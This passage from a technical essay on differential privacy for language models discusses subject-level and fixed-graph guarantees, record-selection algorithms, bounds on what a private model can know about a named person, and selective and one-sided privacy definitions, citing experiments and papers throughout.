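The trainer keeps the first article, rejects the second because the council leader has already appeared, keeps the third and rejects the fourth. Without the mayor, the first article disappears, so the trainer keeps the second, rejects the third and keeps the fourth. Removing one person has reversed every later decision, but the noise is only large enough to hide a change of one article. Methods that avoid this problem exist for simpler tasks, such as counting a network's edges, but even those involve solving an optimisation problem with one variable per edge. Private training would need something similar for every parameter at every step.

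Ganesh and colleagues doubt that anyone could exploit the difference between fixed-graph and node DP on realistic data. They know only of fragile counterexamples, but they leave the question open.

### Choosing which records to keep

To train with fixed-graph DP, the trainer selects a set of records in which nobody appears more than k times, then runs DP-SGD with enough noise to hide any k of them. Averaging each person's gradients before clipping often worked better when each record had one contributor, but it is not straightforward when people share records. If a record belongs to both Alice and Bob, changing Alice's data also changes Bob's average.

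When every record has one owner, the selection is easy because one can simply keep up to k records from each person. With shared records, finding the largest permitted set is *NP-hard*, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. Ganesh and colleagues prove this by converting a known hard problem, *independent set*, into it. The independent set problem is to choose as many points in a network as possible without choosing two that are connected. The conversion turns every point into a record and every connection into a person who appears in exactly the two records at its ends. With k = 1, two connected records can't both stay because they share a person, so a fast method for selecting records would also solve the independent set problem. The selection remains hard even if no record has more than three people.

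A simple *greedy* approximation works well in practice. It sorts the records by number of people, fewest first, and goes through the list once, keeping each record unless one of its people already appears in k kept records.

Ganesh and colleagues tried this on 1.9 million abstracts of scientific papers, each linked to all of its authors. With a cap of two papers per author, the greedy algorithm kept 370,019 abstracts, and an exact solver found that the maximum was 374,663. With a cap of three, the numbers were 475,831 and 482,128. The solver could not finish for larger caps. The greedy selection needed at most 1.25% more noise than the best one, so the difficulty of finding the best selection mattered little here. The cap had a much larger effect, since a limit of two removed about four fifths of the data.

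They then used the selected abstracts to fine-tune BERT-Tiny, a very small language model that learns by filling in missing words, at ε between 4 and 64. Letting the algorithm make another pass and add second copies of some records helped at every ε, because the copies filled the remaining places of authors below the cap and a larger dataset needs less noise. An exact solver added too many copies. With a cap of two, it filled 462,001 places with only 231,335 different abstracts, and the resulting models were worse than those trained on the greedy selection.

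The greedy algorithm also changes what kind of text remains. Because it starts with the records that have the fewest people, it tends to drop papers with many authors, which were better training material. Ganesh and colleagues compared the greedy selection with a random selection that ignored the cap but had the same size and noise. The greedy selection did worse, by about as much as lowering ε by a factor of 1.4 or more. They tried to correct this by alternating between papers with few and many authors, but for the abstracts it was always better to keep as many records as possible. In news, the same algorithm would tend to keep profiles of one person and drop reports on debates, trials and negotiations.

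The cap discards more data when records are spread unevenly across people, and fame is very uneven. In artificial networks where a few people had far more records than the rest, the algorithm kept only 32% to 60% as many records as in evenly distributed networks of the same size.

The ε values for the abstracts assume larger batches than the researchers used, as in some of the studies of single contributors, so they are suitable for comparison but are not guarantees. The people in this experiment were authors, whose names are listed with every paper. The method would work the same way for the people a text is about if the trainer had a similar list of them.

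### A cap of ten articles per person

Suppose a trainer has a million news articles, each naming at least one of 2,000 prominent people, and allows each person to appear in at most ten. Each article counts toward at least one person's limit, so the trainer can keep at most 2,000 × 10 = 20,000 articles, or 2% of the collection. If every article names two of these people, the maximum falls to 10,000.

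A higher cap keeps more articles but requires more noise. With a cap of 500, all million articles could stay if each named one person and every person appeared in the same number of articles. Real coverage is less even. If the second most famous person appears half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on, the most famous appears in about 122,000 articles and the least famous in 61. A cap of 500 would then keep about 379,000 articles, and a cap of 10 would keep 20,000.

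If each training step uses all the remaining articles, the noise must now be 50 times larger to hide groups of 500 instead of 10. There are at most 50 times as many articles to offset it, so the noise is no smaller relative to the batch. Whatever the cap, the number of people sets the limit, so hiding any one of 2,000 people is at best about as hard as training with example-level DP on 2,000 records.

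To get VaultGemma's ε and δ for each person while taking only 100 steps, which is very few for a language model, the trainer would need about 13,000 times as much noise, relative to the batch, as in VaultGemma's training. In the small GPT-2 experiment with invented facts, a ratio of about 9,000 was enough to stop the model from learning any of them.

A web-scale dataset also contains billions of sequences that name nobody prominent. A cap would not affect these sequences, and they would make the batches larger, so the model could still learn grammar, chemistry and cooking. It would learn less about politics, sport, business and recent history. This conflict between privacy and learning about those subjects would remain even if the trainer knew exactly whom each article was about.

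### Patients with records at several hospitals

Researchers at Oracle Labs developed subject-level DP for a setting where subjects are easier to identify. In this setting, several hospitals or shops train a model together, each on its own records, without sharing them. In the literature on federated learning, each organisation is a "user", so ordinary user-level DP hides whether a hospital or shop took part. Marathe and Kanani (2021) point out in *Subject Granular Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* that this does not protect a customer who buys from several shops. Under their definition, neighbouring datasets differ by all the data about one person, whichever organisations hold it.

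Marathe, Kanani and colleagues (2022), in a longer version of *Subject Granular Differential Privacy in Federated Learning*, tested three algorithms. In the first, called LocalGroupDP, each organisation trains as follows:

1. Draw a random batch of records and clip each gradient to length C.
2. Count how many records each person has in the batch, and call the largest number Z.
3. Add the clipped gradients, with enough noise to hide any group of Z records.
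4. Update the model, and after several batches send it to a server that averages the models from all organisations.

The second step can leak information because Z depends on the private data. Removing a person can lower Z, which reduces the noise. An observer who knows the other records could notice the reduction because it affects every parameter at once. A strict guarantee would have to fix the group size in advance or account for this leak.

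The second algorithm, HiGradAvgDP, averages each person's clipped gradients within a batch, so that nobody contributes more than C. It resembles user-level sampling but draws records instead of people, so someone with many records appears in many more batches, and the noise must grow in proportion to the largest number of records per person. The third, UserLDP, clips the gradient of a whole batch and adds enough noise to hide all of it.

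People who appear at several organisations need extra protection. If sixteen hospitals each reveal a little about the same patient, the privacy losses accumulate as they would over sixteen times as many training steps. The longer paper corrects Marathe and Kanani's 2021 argument that hiding a person within each organisation was enough.

Marathe and colleagues simulated sixteen organisations with two public datasets. FEMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits from 3,500 people, with an average of 145 images each. The other contains the lines of 660 characters in Shakespeare's plays, with an average of 4,484 examples each. They treated each writer and character as a subject and spread each subject's data evenly over the organisations. All the private models had a stated guarantee of ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

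| Method | Handwriting | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|
| Example-level DP, compared with no privacy | 8% worse | 22% worse |
| LocalGroupDP, compared with example-level DP | 15% worse | 18% worse |
| HiGradAvgDP, compared with example-level DP | 22% worse | worst of all |

UserLDP did far worse than LocalGroupDP on both datasets. For LocalGroupDP, the largest group in a batch usually contained three records, which left a third of the privacy budget for each. When the researchers distributed each person's handwriting unevenly among the organisations, the typical group grew to six records and accuracy fell below 50%. HiGradAvgDP's performance dropped most on Shakespeare because the average character had about 280 examples at each organisation, compared with 9 for the average writer.

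Achieving the stated guarantee would probably reduce accuracy more than the paper reports. To make up for the sixteen organisations, the researchers cut the number of training rounds to a quarter. But the paper says that the privacy loss grows with the square root of the number of steps. By that rule, they should have cut the rounds to a sixteenth, and cutting them to a quarter would give an ε of about 8 instead of 4. When they added more noise instead of cutting rounds, accuracy was consistently lower.

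Subject-level protection is useful because attackers do not need a person's actual records to infer whether that person was in the training data. *Subject Membership Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* (Suri, Kanani and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker who has other samples of someone's handwriting and checks whether the model makes unusually small errors on them. The attack reached an F1 score of 0.8 when the attacker knew whether just five other people were in the training data. An F1 score combines the share of the attacker's accusations that are correct with the share of participants the attacker finds, and 1 is perfect. The attack was much more successful when training combined a person's data from several organisations, even though the records never left those organisations.

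DP reduced this risk but made the models less accurate. *Subject Data Auditing via Source Inference Attack in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2024) reports that example-level DP only slightly weakened such attacks on two of three datasets, and subject-level DP was the stronger defence.

These datasets are much simpler than news. Every image has one writer and every line has one speaker, so the "subjects" are contributors whose records are in several places. None of the three algorithms handles a record about more than one person, such as an article about both the mayor and the council leader.

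### Working out whom a text is about

All of these methods need to know which people each record belongs to. Emails list their senders and recipients, and hospitals assign patient numbers. Ganesh and colleagues assume that such information is available, and mention photographs as a case where it may be hard to obtain because someone would first have to identify the faces. Most web text has the same problem. A trainer would need software to find every mention of every person, and several things make this difficult:

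- Many people share a name. If the software treats two people called Anna Schmidt as one, they share a cap of ten articles. Both keep their protection, and the only cost is lost data.
- One person can have several names. If the software treats "Maria Lopez" and "Mayor Lopez" as different people, the mayor gets two caps and can appear in twenty articles. Nicknames, misspellings and other alphabets add more.
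- Some descriptions contain no name. "The mayor" means different people in different towns and years, and "the candidate who won by twelve votes" makes sense only to someone who knows the election.
- Pronouns depend on earlier text. If a long profile fills five training sequences, the mayor's name may appear only in the first, while the other four say "she". The software would have to label the profile before the training pipeline cuts it up.

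A missed mention weakens the guarantee because the record doesn't count towards the person's cap. Suppose the mayor appears in 10,000 records, the software recognises the mayor in 99% of them, and the cap is ten. The trainer keeps ten of the 9,900 recognised records. The 100 that the software missed also stay, unless someone else's cap removes them. If they all stay, the mayor is in 110 records, but the noise is only large enough to hide ten. If the stated guarantee is ε = 2 and ε grows linearly with the number of records, the real guarantee is ε = 22.

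To keep the number of missed records below ten, the software would have to recognise more than 99.9% of them. For someone with 100,000 records, it would have to recognise more than 99.99%. The baker, who appears in one article, loses nothing if the software misses that article, because a single record is within the cap. Mistakes therefore do the most damage to people with many records, who need the cap most. Missed records may also be more sensitive than average, since people who spread gossip have reasons to avoid using names.

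Taking the labels from the text also complicates fixed-graph DP. Replacing the body of an email with a recipe would leave Alice and Bob in the header, but if someone replaced an article about the mayor's surgery with a recipe, the software would no longer connect it to the mayor. Fixed-graph DP nevertheless compares the real dataset with one where the recipe still carries the mayor's label. The proof that selecting records does not weaken the privacy guarantee requires the selection to ignore their text, but here the text determines the labels, and the labels determine the selection. The formal guarantee therefore holds only if one treats the labels as given, and it does not cover what they reveal.

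A cautious trainer could add a label whenever in doubt, because missing a label weakens someone's privacy, while adding a wrong one means losing some data. In the extreme case that Marathe and Kanani describe, an organisation that cannot tell whom its records are about may have to assume that they all belong to the same person. A milder rule could count each unexplained mention of "the mayor" against every mayor it might mean. Applying this rule to the million news articles would leave even fewer than 20,000, because every doubtful label would use up one of somebody's ten places.

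## Why a model cannot both hide a person and know about them

A model cannot both protect Mayor Lopez with a small ε and reliably identify her as the mayor, because the definition of DP rules out that combination. This would remain true even if software labeled every passage correctly and better training methods needed less noise.

### The limit on correct answers

Someone asks a language model, "What office does Maria Lopez hold?" Let p be the probability of a correct answer from a model trained on everything. Let q be the probability from a model that the developer trained in the same way after removing every record about Lopez. Under subject-level DP, the two datasets are neighbours. A correct answer is one possible result of the computation, so the basic inequality applies to it:

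p ≤ e^ε · q + δ

The model that never read about Lopez has to guess. With a hundred equally plausible offices, q = 0.01. At ε = 1 and a negligible δ, the fully trained model can answer correctly at most 2.7% of the time. To be right 90% of the time, it needs an ε of at least 4.5, the natural logarithm of 90. (A large δ could also fill the gap, but δ = 0.9 would allow the developer to publish every record about Lopez nine times out of ten.)

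Applying the definition to wrong answers gives another limit, 1 − q ≤ e^ε(1 − p) + δ, which matters when a question is easy to guess. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) proves that a computation satisfies DP exactly when both kinds of limit hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every possible test. The table shows the highest p that satisfies both limits when δ = 0.

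| Question about Lopez | q | Highest p at ε = 1 | Highest p at ε = 4.5 | ε needed for p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no question | 1 in 2 | 82% | 99% | 1.6 |
| Which of ten parties she belongs to | 1 in 10 | 27% | 99% | 2.2 |
| Which of 100 offices she holds | 1 in 100 | 2.7% | 90% | 4.5 |
| Which of 10,000 addresses she lives at | 1 in 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.9% | 9.1 |
| Her ten-digit phone number | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 3.7 billion | 1 in 110 million | 22.9 |

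These limits don't depend on the training method, the size of the model or the amount of computation, so a better algorithm cannot get past them. More data about Lopez doesn't help either, because q here comes from a dataset without any of it. Under example-level DP, by contrast, ten thousand articles about her would teach the model her office. A user can't get round the limit by asking a thousand times and taking the most common reply, because the guarantee covers all the replies together. Training the finished model further on new articles about Lopez would raise p, but the guarantee wouldn't cover those articles.

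A different definition of privacy that made the same promise would have the same problem. Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, gives the example of a model that predicts which advertisement a person will click while its developer treats clicks as private. An accurate model has to capture the information the developer promised to hide. Cyffers concludes that no privacy framework is likely to give a meaningful guarantee in such a case, and calls the use of DP there "privacy-washing".

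The inequality can also be used to test a model's privacy by measuring what it knows about a person. If a model names Lopez's office 90% of the time and a version trained without her records would do so 1% of the time, its subject-level ε for her is at least 4.5, whatever its developer reports. *VaultGemma*'s ε of 2 applies to single sequences, so its subject-level ε can be higher.

### Facts that do not depend on one person's records

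The limit is low only when q is low. If a law sets every mayor's salary by the size of the city, a model can learn the law and a city's population without reading about its mayor, Lopez. Someone who asks what Mayor Lopez of that city earns has already told the model her office, so q is close to 1 and DP barely restricts the answer. The same is true of her minimum age, the length of her term and most of her duties.

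Yes-or-no questions fall in between. An accuracy of 82% at ε = 1 sounds high, but guessing would already give 50%.

Data about other people can reveal a person's private details, as in the parable of Mary the smoker. In *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, Dwork and Naor (2010) give the example of someone who knows only that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. If a database publishes that average, they can work out Gross's exact height, even if her own data is not in the database. Dwork and Naor prove a more general result: under mild technical conditions, for any useful data release, some outside information is harmless alone but exposes a secret when combined with the release.

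### What a model could know about public affairs

In *Is differential privacy the right fit for your problem?*, Damien Desfontaines suggests asking whether a small change in the data could completely change the decisions people make with the results. DP suits the median mortgage in Chicago, which hardly changes when one buyer's data is removed, but the largest mortgage in one postcode might change a lot. For public affairs under subject-level DP, the corresponding question is how much of a topic would remain after removing every record about one person.

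| Topic | What a model could still learn | What it could hardly learn |
|---|---|---|
| An unemployment rate | The rate and its history | Which minister took the blame |
| The content of a law | Its text and how courts apply it | Who drafted it |
| A court ruling | The legal rule, if later cases restate it | Who brought the case and why |
| An election result | Turnout and each party's share of the vote | Who won the race for mayor |
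| A scandal | The reforms that followed | Who did what |

The unemployment rate is the easiest case. It summarises data about millions of people, and the official table names nobody. A news report that quotes the employment minister may count as a record about the minister, but removing the report does not remove the table.

Rulings and laws are harder because people's names become attached to them. In 1966 the US Supreme Court ruled in Ernesto Miranda's case that police must inform suspects in custody of their rights before questioning them. Police manuals and later judgments state this rule thousands of times, usually as the "Miranda warning". If the trainer's software treats each mention as a record about Ernesto Miranda, removing his records also removes much of the evidence for the rule. The model can learn the rule well while learning almost nothing about the man if the software treats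 the phrase as an ordinary legal term. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act, a US law on company accounts named after two members of Congress, raises the same difficulty.

How much DP limits what a model can learn about an election result depends largely on how many people the result involves. Suppose Lopez beat a candidate called Berg, and a model is asked which of them won. Without records about either candidate, it would be right half the time. Removing only Lopez's records might leave articles about Berg's defeat, from which the model could work out the winner. But subject-level DP protects Berg as well, so at ε = 1 the model without Lopez's records can be right at most 82% of the time, and the full model at most 93%. A party's victory in 300 constituencies involves hundreds of candidates. Removing any one candidate's records leaves the records about all the others, so DP hardly limits what the model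 can learn about the overall result.

Under subject-level DP, a model can therefore learn economics, institutions and law fairly well, but very little about who holds power and what they have done with it. It learns least about scandals, because these usually consist entirely of an individual's conduct. Desfontaines notes that searching for unusual individuals conflicts with the basic aim of DP, and much political reporting consists of such searches.

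### Accepting a large ε

A developer could avoid this conflict by choosing an ε large enough for the model to learn Lopez's office. Large values are common in practice. According to *SoK* (2026), a paper on attacks that reconstruct rows of data from synthetic tables, the 2020 US Census used an ε of about 19.61. *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (2025) reports that some applications go above 50. It argues that such systems provide no real guarantee, though their developers confidently describe the data as "DP-protected".

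This criticism is largely correct for simple yes-or-no secrets. *SoK* gives the example of *randomised response*, in which people answer a sensitive question truthfully with a fixed probability and otherwise give the opposite answer. At an ε of about 2.2, 90% of the published answers are true. Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?* that at ε = 7 or above, an attacker could in the worst case tell with at least 99.9% accuracy whether someone's record was in the data.

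But the same ε protects much more when there are many possible answers. Cyffers compares a yes-or-no question with a choice among 3,790 emoji. With randomised response at ε ≈ 1.1, people give their true answer to the yes-or-no question 75% of the time, but their true emoji less than 0.1% of the time. Reporting the true emoji 75% of the time would take an ε of about 9.33.

Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli (2026), in *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy*, work out how far this extends for entire records. They measure the privacy budget by a number ρ, where a ρ of about 1.05 gives ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Their attacker knows all the training data except one record, which consists of d numbers, and tries to reconstruct that record from the model. When the numbers vary independently, no attack can reconstruct the record accurately if ρ is far below d. They also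 give an attack on a private linear regression model that succeeds when ρ is far above d. An attacker can usually tell whether a record was in the data at a much smaller ρ, as long as it is well above 1.

For a record of 1,000 independent numbers that follow a bell curve, their formula shows that the attacker's squared error is at least e^(−2ρ/1,000) times the error from always guessing the average. At ρ = 10, which corresponds to an ε of about 31, the attacker still makes at least 98% of that error. For a record with a single number, the same budget guarantees practically no protection. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues find that protection depends on the *effective* number of dimensions. If a record has thousands of numbers that vary in only a few independent ways, the budget has to be small compared with those few.

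A large ε could thus stop a model from reproducing Lopez's complete medical file without hiding whether she had heart surgery. In the table of questions about Lopez, ε = 4.5 is just enough for the model to identify her office. It also protects her phone number but allows up to 99% accuracy on a yes-or-no question about her health. The guarantee protects facts that are hard to guess, which are often not the most sensitive ones.

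The privacy budget ε covers all facts about a person together, so a model needs a larger ε to learn more about Lopez's public work. If a model trained without her records has a 1% chance of guessing each of ten independent facts about that work, its chance of stating all ten correctly is 1 in 10²⁰. Raising that chance to 90% requires an ε of at least 46. An ε of 37 is already large enough to let a model reveal a sixteen-digit card number.

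In principle, a model could use nearly all of its privacy budget on public facts and have little left for private ones. If ε is 4.5 and the model names the right office 90% of the time, it can report the surgery at most about 14% of the time, assuming that a model without Lopez's records would report it 5% of the time and that the two guesses are independent. But raising ε to 7.5 would remove nearly all of this protection. To choose ε, a developer would have to know in advance how easily a model could guess each fact. DP-SGD also cannot direct the budget to chosen facts.

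Real attacks are often much less successful than these limits allow. Lowy and colleagues explain part of the gap by considering an attacker who doesn't know which records are in the dataset, only that the developer drew half of a larger pool at random. For one common private method and certain kinds of data, ε = 7.5 then protects people as well as ε = 0.1 would in the worst case, so an attacker guesses correctly whether a record was included at most 52.5% of the time. This is encouraging for a hospital patient whose presence in the data is a secret, but it matters much less for Lopez. Everyone can assume that a web-scale dataset contains articles about her, so she needs protection against what the model reveals from them.

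### Hiding the text but not the names

Fixed-graph DP protects the text of every record about a person but does not hide who appears in which record. It might seem to let a model learn public facts about that person, since names alone can reveal a lot. For example, if Lopez appears with the council in hundreds of articles, she is probably a local politician.

But her office is part of the text, so the limit on p still applies. The only change is that q now comes from a model trained with unrelated text in place of every article about Lopez.

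A developer could raise q by giving the model the list of who appears with whom. If the list raised the chance of guessing the right office from 1% to 30%, the model could be right up to 74% of the time at ε = 1. Fixed-graph DP would permit this, but it would expose the list that Ganesh and colleagues advise trainers to keep secret.

### Looking facts up instead of learning them

A model does not have to remember who the mayor is if it can look it up. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, software searches a collection of documents when a user asks a question and adds the relevant passages to the model's input. The developer could train the model with strict subject-level DP, so that it learns to read and write but learns hardly anything about Lopez. The software could then retrieve the fact that she is mayor from the city's website.

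Retrieving facts about a person through a search system keeps the privacy guarantee for the trained parameters, so anyone who downloads the model without the search system learns almost nothing about that person from it. Retrieval also makes facts easier to change. If a newspaper corrects or removes an article, the system can reflect the change as soon as it updates its index. By contrast, *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) warns that language models can make information harder to correct or erase.

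But the guarantee for training does not cover the documents that the system retrieves. Someone who asks about Lopez and gets a correct answer learns the same thing whether it came from the parameters or from a website. The developer could add noise to the replies to satisfy DP for the retrieved documents too, but then the limit on p applies again. At ε = 0.1 per reply, the system could name the right office only 1.1% of the time. The privacy losses would also add up over many questions. After 1,000 replies, the total ε would be 100 by simple addition, or about 27 (with δ = 10⁻⁶) by a tighter formula that Kairouz and colleagues quote and then improve on. Ramesh and colleagues name this accumulation as a remaining difficulty for private retrieval.

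A useful retrieval system therefore has to treat its documents as public. Privacy then depends on whoever decides what the search covers and who may use it. Training with DP protected the baker well, but a system that searches the local newspaper's archive can find the one article about the bakery for anyone who asks. The operator could hide the baker by limiting the search to official websites, but that would also hide the newspaper's investigation of the mayor.

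The system also has to detect when to search. Privately trained models tend to make false statements about things they have only half learned, so a model that answers from memory could confidently name the wrong mayor. A model that has learned nothing about current politicians may also miss connections. For example, it might miss that the company director in one document is married to the minister in another, unless the search happens to return a third document that mentions the marriage.

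### The dispute over public facts

Some philosophers would say that facts in the public record are not private. In 1983, W. A. Parent proposed that a person has privacy to the extent that others do not possess undocumented personal knowledge about them. He called a personal fact "documented" if it is in the public record, which, according to Lee in *W. A. Parent on Privacy*, includes newspapers, court proceedings and other official documents open to inspection. Lopez's office is documented, so by this definition a model that reports it does not reduce her privacy, and subject-level DP would be hiding a fact that needs no protection.

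Parent accepted that public documents can contain very personal information, and gave the example of a record that two men were arrested many years ago for homosexual activities. A model could now give that information to any employer or neighbour who asked about either man. Someone who shares Parent's view can call this cruel, but cannot call it a loss of privacy.

Helen Nissenbaum took the opposing side in *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age* (1998). She described growing resentment that information about people's commercial and public lives was routinely recorded, analyzed and passed on, which she called "the problem of privacy in public". Her later theory of *contextual integrity* judges a flow of information by its sender, subject, recipient, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared. Cyffers uses the theory to explain why people may object when an inventor's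 contact details pass from a patent through a language model into targeted advertising. The patent made the details public for a different purpose.

Collecting scattered facts can cause harm even when each one is harmless on its own. A race result might show which running club Lopez belongs to, the club's website might list its training times, and a school newsletter might mention which bus her daughter takes. A stalker with all three facts could work out when the daughter will be alone. Before search engines and language models, finding them might have taken days.

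The same kind of compilation can also serve the public. A reporter who connects the mayor's shareholdings, a company's list of directors and the minutes of a council vote may expose corruption that none of them reveals alone. A rule against combining public facts about officials would therefore protect some of them from justified scrutiny. Whether a compilation is harmful depends on what it reveals and who uses it, and DP accounts for neither.

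Brown and colleagues agree with Nissenbaum that public availability is a poor guide to what people expect. People may post private information to hurt someone, and a social media post that anyone can read may be meant only for friends. They also reject judging whether a fact is private by how many people know it. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, leaked documents about shell companies, in confidence for over a year before publishing anything. They conclude that developers should train language models on text that people explicitly produced for public use, such as a city's announcement of its new mayor, and not on text like a neighbour's post about the mayor's daughter.

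Neither Parent nor Nissenbaum draws a line between public and private that matches the protection DP gives. Under example-level DP, protection depends on how many records repeat a fact, which neither of them uses as the test. Subject-level DP limits the harm from compilation because it covers everything about Lopez together, but it also hides her office and her votes. Allowing the model to learn her office and votes while protecting the rest would require a privacy definition that exempts certain people or facts, and someone would have to decide which ones.

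## Formal guarantees that cover only some people or some facts

Researchers have proposed several privacy definitions that exempt some people, records or facts so that a model can learn them freely. Suppose a web dataset contains 50,000 articles about a senator's votes and speeches, 40 posts that repeat a leaked diagnosis, and one page with the senator's home address. A developer wants the model to learn from the articles without revealing the diagnosis or the address, setting aside who has the authority to decide what is public. Example-level DP with ε = 1 protects the address well, but if ε grows linearly with the number of examples that contain a fact, the diagnosis gets a much weaker guarantee of ε = 40.

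### Exempting people

Kearns, Roth and colleagues (2015), in *Privacy for the Protected (Only)*, divide a population into protected people and *targeted* people, who get no privacy guarantee. In their examples, an intelligence agency searches phone records for terrorists and a health agency traces an epidemic. The data is a network of contacts. Two networks are neighbours if they differ only in the contacts of one protected person and everyone has the same status in both. The agency can find out anyone's status, but each investigation costs money, so it uses the network to decide whom to investigate:

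1. Start from one known target and investigate that person's contacts. Whenever a contact turns out to be a target, investigate their contacts too.
2. When no contacts of known targets remain, score everyone else by how many contacts they share with known targets, and add Laplace noise to the scores.
3. Investigate people in order of their noisy scores until another target turns up, then return to step 1.

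Step 1 needs no noise, because the targets it finds depend only on links between targets, which the definition does not protect. A search that finds k separate groups of targets has a total ε of k − 1 times the ε of one noisy search. Kearns and colleagues tested this on a network of 235,710 film actors with artificially chosen targets and ε = 0.05 per noisy search, and the total e^ε stayed below 2. The noise barely affected the search when most targets belonged to one large group, but slowed it when they were spread over several smaller ones.

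A developer could apply the same division to text by training without noise on records that name only public figures and using subject-level DP for everyone else. The model could then learn the senator's votes in detail, but it could also learn her diagnosis and address. She would be worse off than under example-level DP, which at least protects the address. Her constituents would be better protected, since an article about the senator and a constituent would count as a record about the constituent. Her daughter might not be, because a page that gives the senator's address also shows where the daughter lives, even if it never names her.

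Personalised privacy budgets are less drastic, because they give each person or record its own ε. *Have it your way* (Boenisch, Mühl and colleagues, 2023) adapts DP-SGD to do this by changing how it samples data and adds noise. Neighbouring datasets can still differ in any one unit, but the permitted ratio of output probabilities depends on which unit differs.

Budgets for individual records could separate the senator's votes from her health, which one large budget for her would not do because it would cover all facts about her together. The developer could give the articles very large budgets and each of the 40 posts ε = 0.025, so that the posts together have ε = 1. To do this, the developer would have to find all 40 posts and know that they contain the same secret.

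*Limits of Personalizing Differential Privacy Budgets* (2026) compares personalised methods with a simpler alternative that drops some data points and gives the rest the same carefully chosen budget. The simpler method's guarantee is easier to audit and explain. For the senator, the developer could drop the posts and the address page and train on the articles with a large ε.

### Exempting records

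Leaving out sensitive records can itself reveal something. *One-sided Differential Privacy* (Doudalis, Kotsogiannis et al., 2017) describes a building that tracks people's locations but treats the smokers' lounge as sensitive. If Alice asks where Bob is and the system returns nothing, she knows he is in the lounge. The paper calls this an *exclusion attack* and shows that personalised privacy allows it.

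In one-sided DP, a policy labels each record as sensitive or non-sensitive. A neighbouring dataset replaces one sensitive record with any other record. No result may be much more likely with the sensitive record than with its replacement, but the reverse is allowed. An algorithm can therefore publish a non-sensitive record that it would never publish if the record were sensitive.

The simplest algorithm withholds every sensitive record and publishes each non-sensitive one, unaltered, with probability 1 − e^(−ε), or 63% at ε = 1. At this setting, the system always withholds Bob's location if he is in the lounge and withholds it 37% of the time if he is elsewhere. Withholding is therefore e times as likely when he is in the lounge, the largest ratio that ε = 1 permits.

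For the senator, this algorithm would keep about 31,600 of the 50,000 articles and drop all the posts and the address page. The developer could then train without adding noise. Even at ε = 0.1, about 4,800 articles would remain, easily enough for the model to learn her office and her best-known votes. Heavily repeated public facts survive random deletion. But if only one newspaper article reported that she owned shares in a defence company, the algorithm would delete it 37% of the time at ε = 1.

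Doudalis and colleagues tested the method on location data from 64 Wi-Fi access points. Classifiers trained on the published records were almost as accurate as those trained without privacy, whereas a classifier with ordinary DP did about as well as one that had no access to the data.

The algorithm never uses the text of the 40 posts, so it cannot reveal the diagnosis from them. It does much less to hide that someone labelled them as sensitive. If the developer publishes the remaining dataset, an outsider can search it for the posts and find none. At ε = 1, the probability that 40 non-sensitive posts would all be missing by chance is about 4 in 10¹⁸. The proof that one-sided DP prevents exclusion attacks assumes that the attacker knows of no correlations between records, a limitation that *Privacy Leakage over Dependent Attributes in One-Sided Differential Privacy* (2021) also discusses.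 The 40 posts are highly correlated because they all repeat one story.

### Protecting parts of a text

A single article can contain both the senator's vote and her address. Shi, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Selective Differential Privacy for Language Modeling*, therefore label individual tokens instead of whole records. Under *selective DP*, two datasets are neighbours if they differ only in the sensitive tokens of one record. "My ID is 123" and "My ID is 456" are neighbours if the policy treats numbers as sensitive, but "Hello there" and "Hi there" are not.

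Their first algorithm worked only for recurrent networks. It trained normally on most tokens and applied clipping and noise only to calculations that involved sensitive ones. On a collection of Wikipedia articles in which they treated all digits as sensitive, 2.8% of the tokens, the model had a perplexity of 160. Standard DP-SGD gave 306 with almost the same ε of about 4.9, and training without privacy gave 61. In simulated customer-service conversations, where 18.3% of tokens were sensitive, the advantage was much smaller, with a perplexity of 10.4 compared with 11.8 for standard DP-SGD.

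The two ε values do not promise the same thing, because selective DP leaves most of each record unprotected. The 2021 paper treats them as comparable, but Shi, Shea and colleagues (2022), in *Just Fine-tune Twice*, say that they are not. Their newer method works with modern language models:

1. Use software to find the sensitive tokens and replace them with placeholders.
2. Fine-tune the model on this redacted text without noise.
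3. Fine-tune it again on the original text with DP-SGD.

The noisy stage lets the model learn something from the sensitive tokens, such as what a phone number looks like. In one test with GPT-2, the policy covered names, dates, places and other named entities, which made up about 16% of tokens. The two-stage method gave a perplexity of 22.6, compared with 24.3 for redaction alone and 27.1 for DP-SGD alone. When the policy also covered pronouns, subjects and objects, it applied to about 35% of tokens, and perplexity was 38.7 with redaction alone and 25.6 with the two-stage method.

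Selective DP still treats the 40 posts about the senator as 40 separate units, because neighbouring datasets differ in only one record. If the second stage uses DP-SGD with ε = 2.58, as in some of these experiments, the combined ε is about 103 for the diagnosis, compared with 2.58 for the address.

The available detectors also work poorly for Senator Ruiz. A named-entity detector would remove her name from "Senator Ruiz voted against the farm bill", so the noiseless stage would not teach the model who cast the vote. In the posts, it would remove her name but leave the illness. A useful policy would have to keep her name and hide the illness only where it refers to her.

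### Reweighting the sensitive tokens

More recent methods are meant to make selective protection more efficient. Yu, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Token-Weighted Differential Privacy for LLMs*, follow ordinary fine-tuning with a short round of DP-SGD in which non-sensitive tokens count about a fifth as much as sensitive ones. They describe this as directing noise at the parameters that store secrets, but the algorithm adds the same amount of noise to every parameter. It changes only how much each token contributes to the gradient.

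To test the method, they inserted the phrase "My ID is 341752" into the training data ten times. They then ranked all million possible six-digit numbers by the probability the model assigned to them. The true number would rank first if the model had fully memorised the phrase, and around 500,000 on average if it had learned nothing about it. The ranks below follow from their published scores for the smallest GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text.

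| Training method | Perplexity | Approximate rank of the true number |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 20.5 | 3,800 |
| Redaction only, with this number missed | 24.7 | 21,000 |
| Just Fine-tune Twice | 23.5 | 144,000 |
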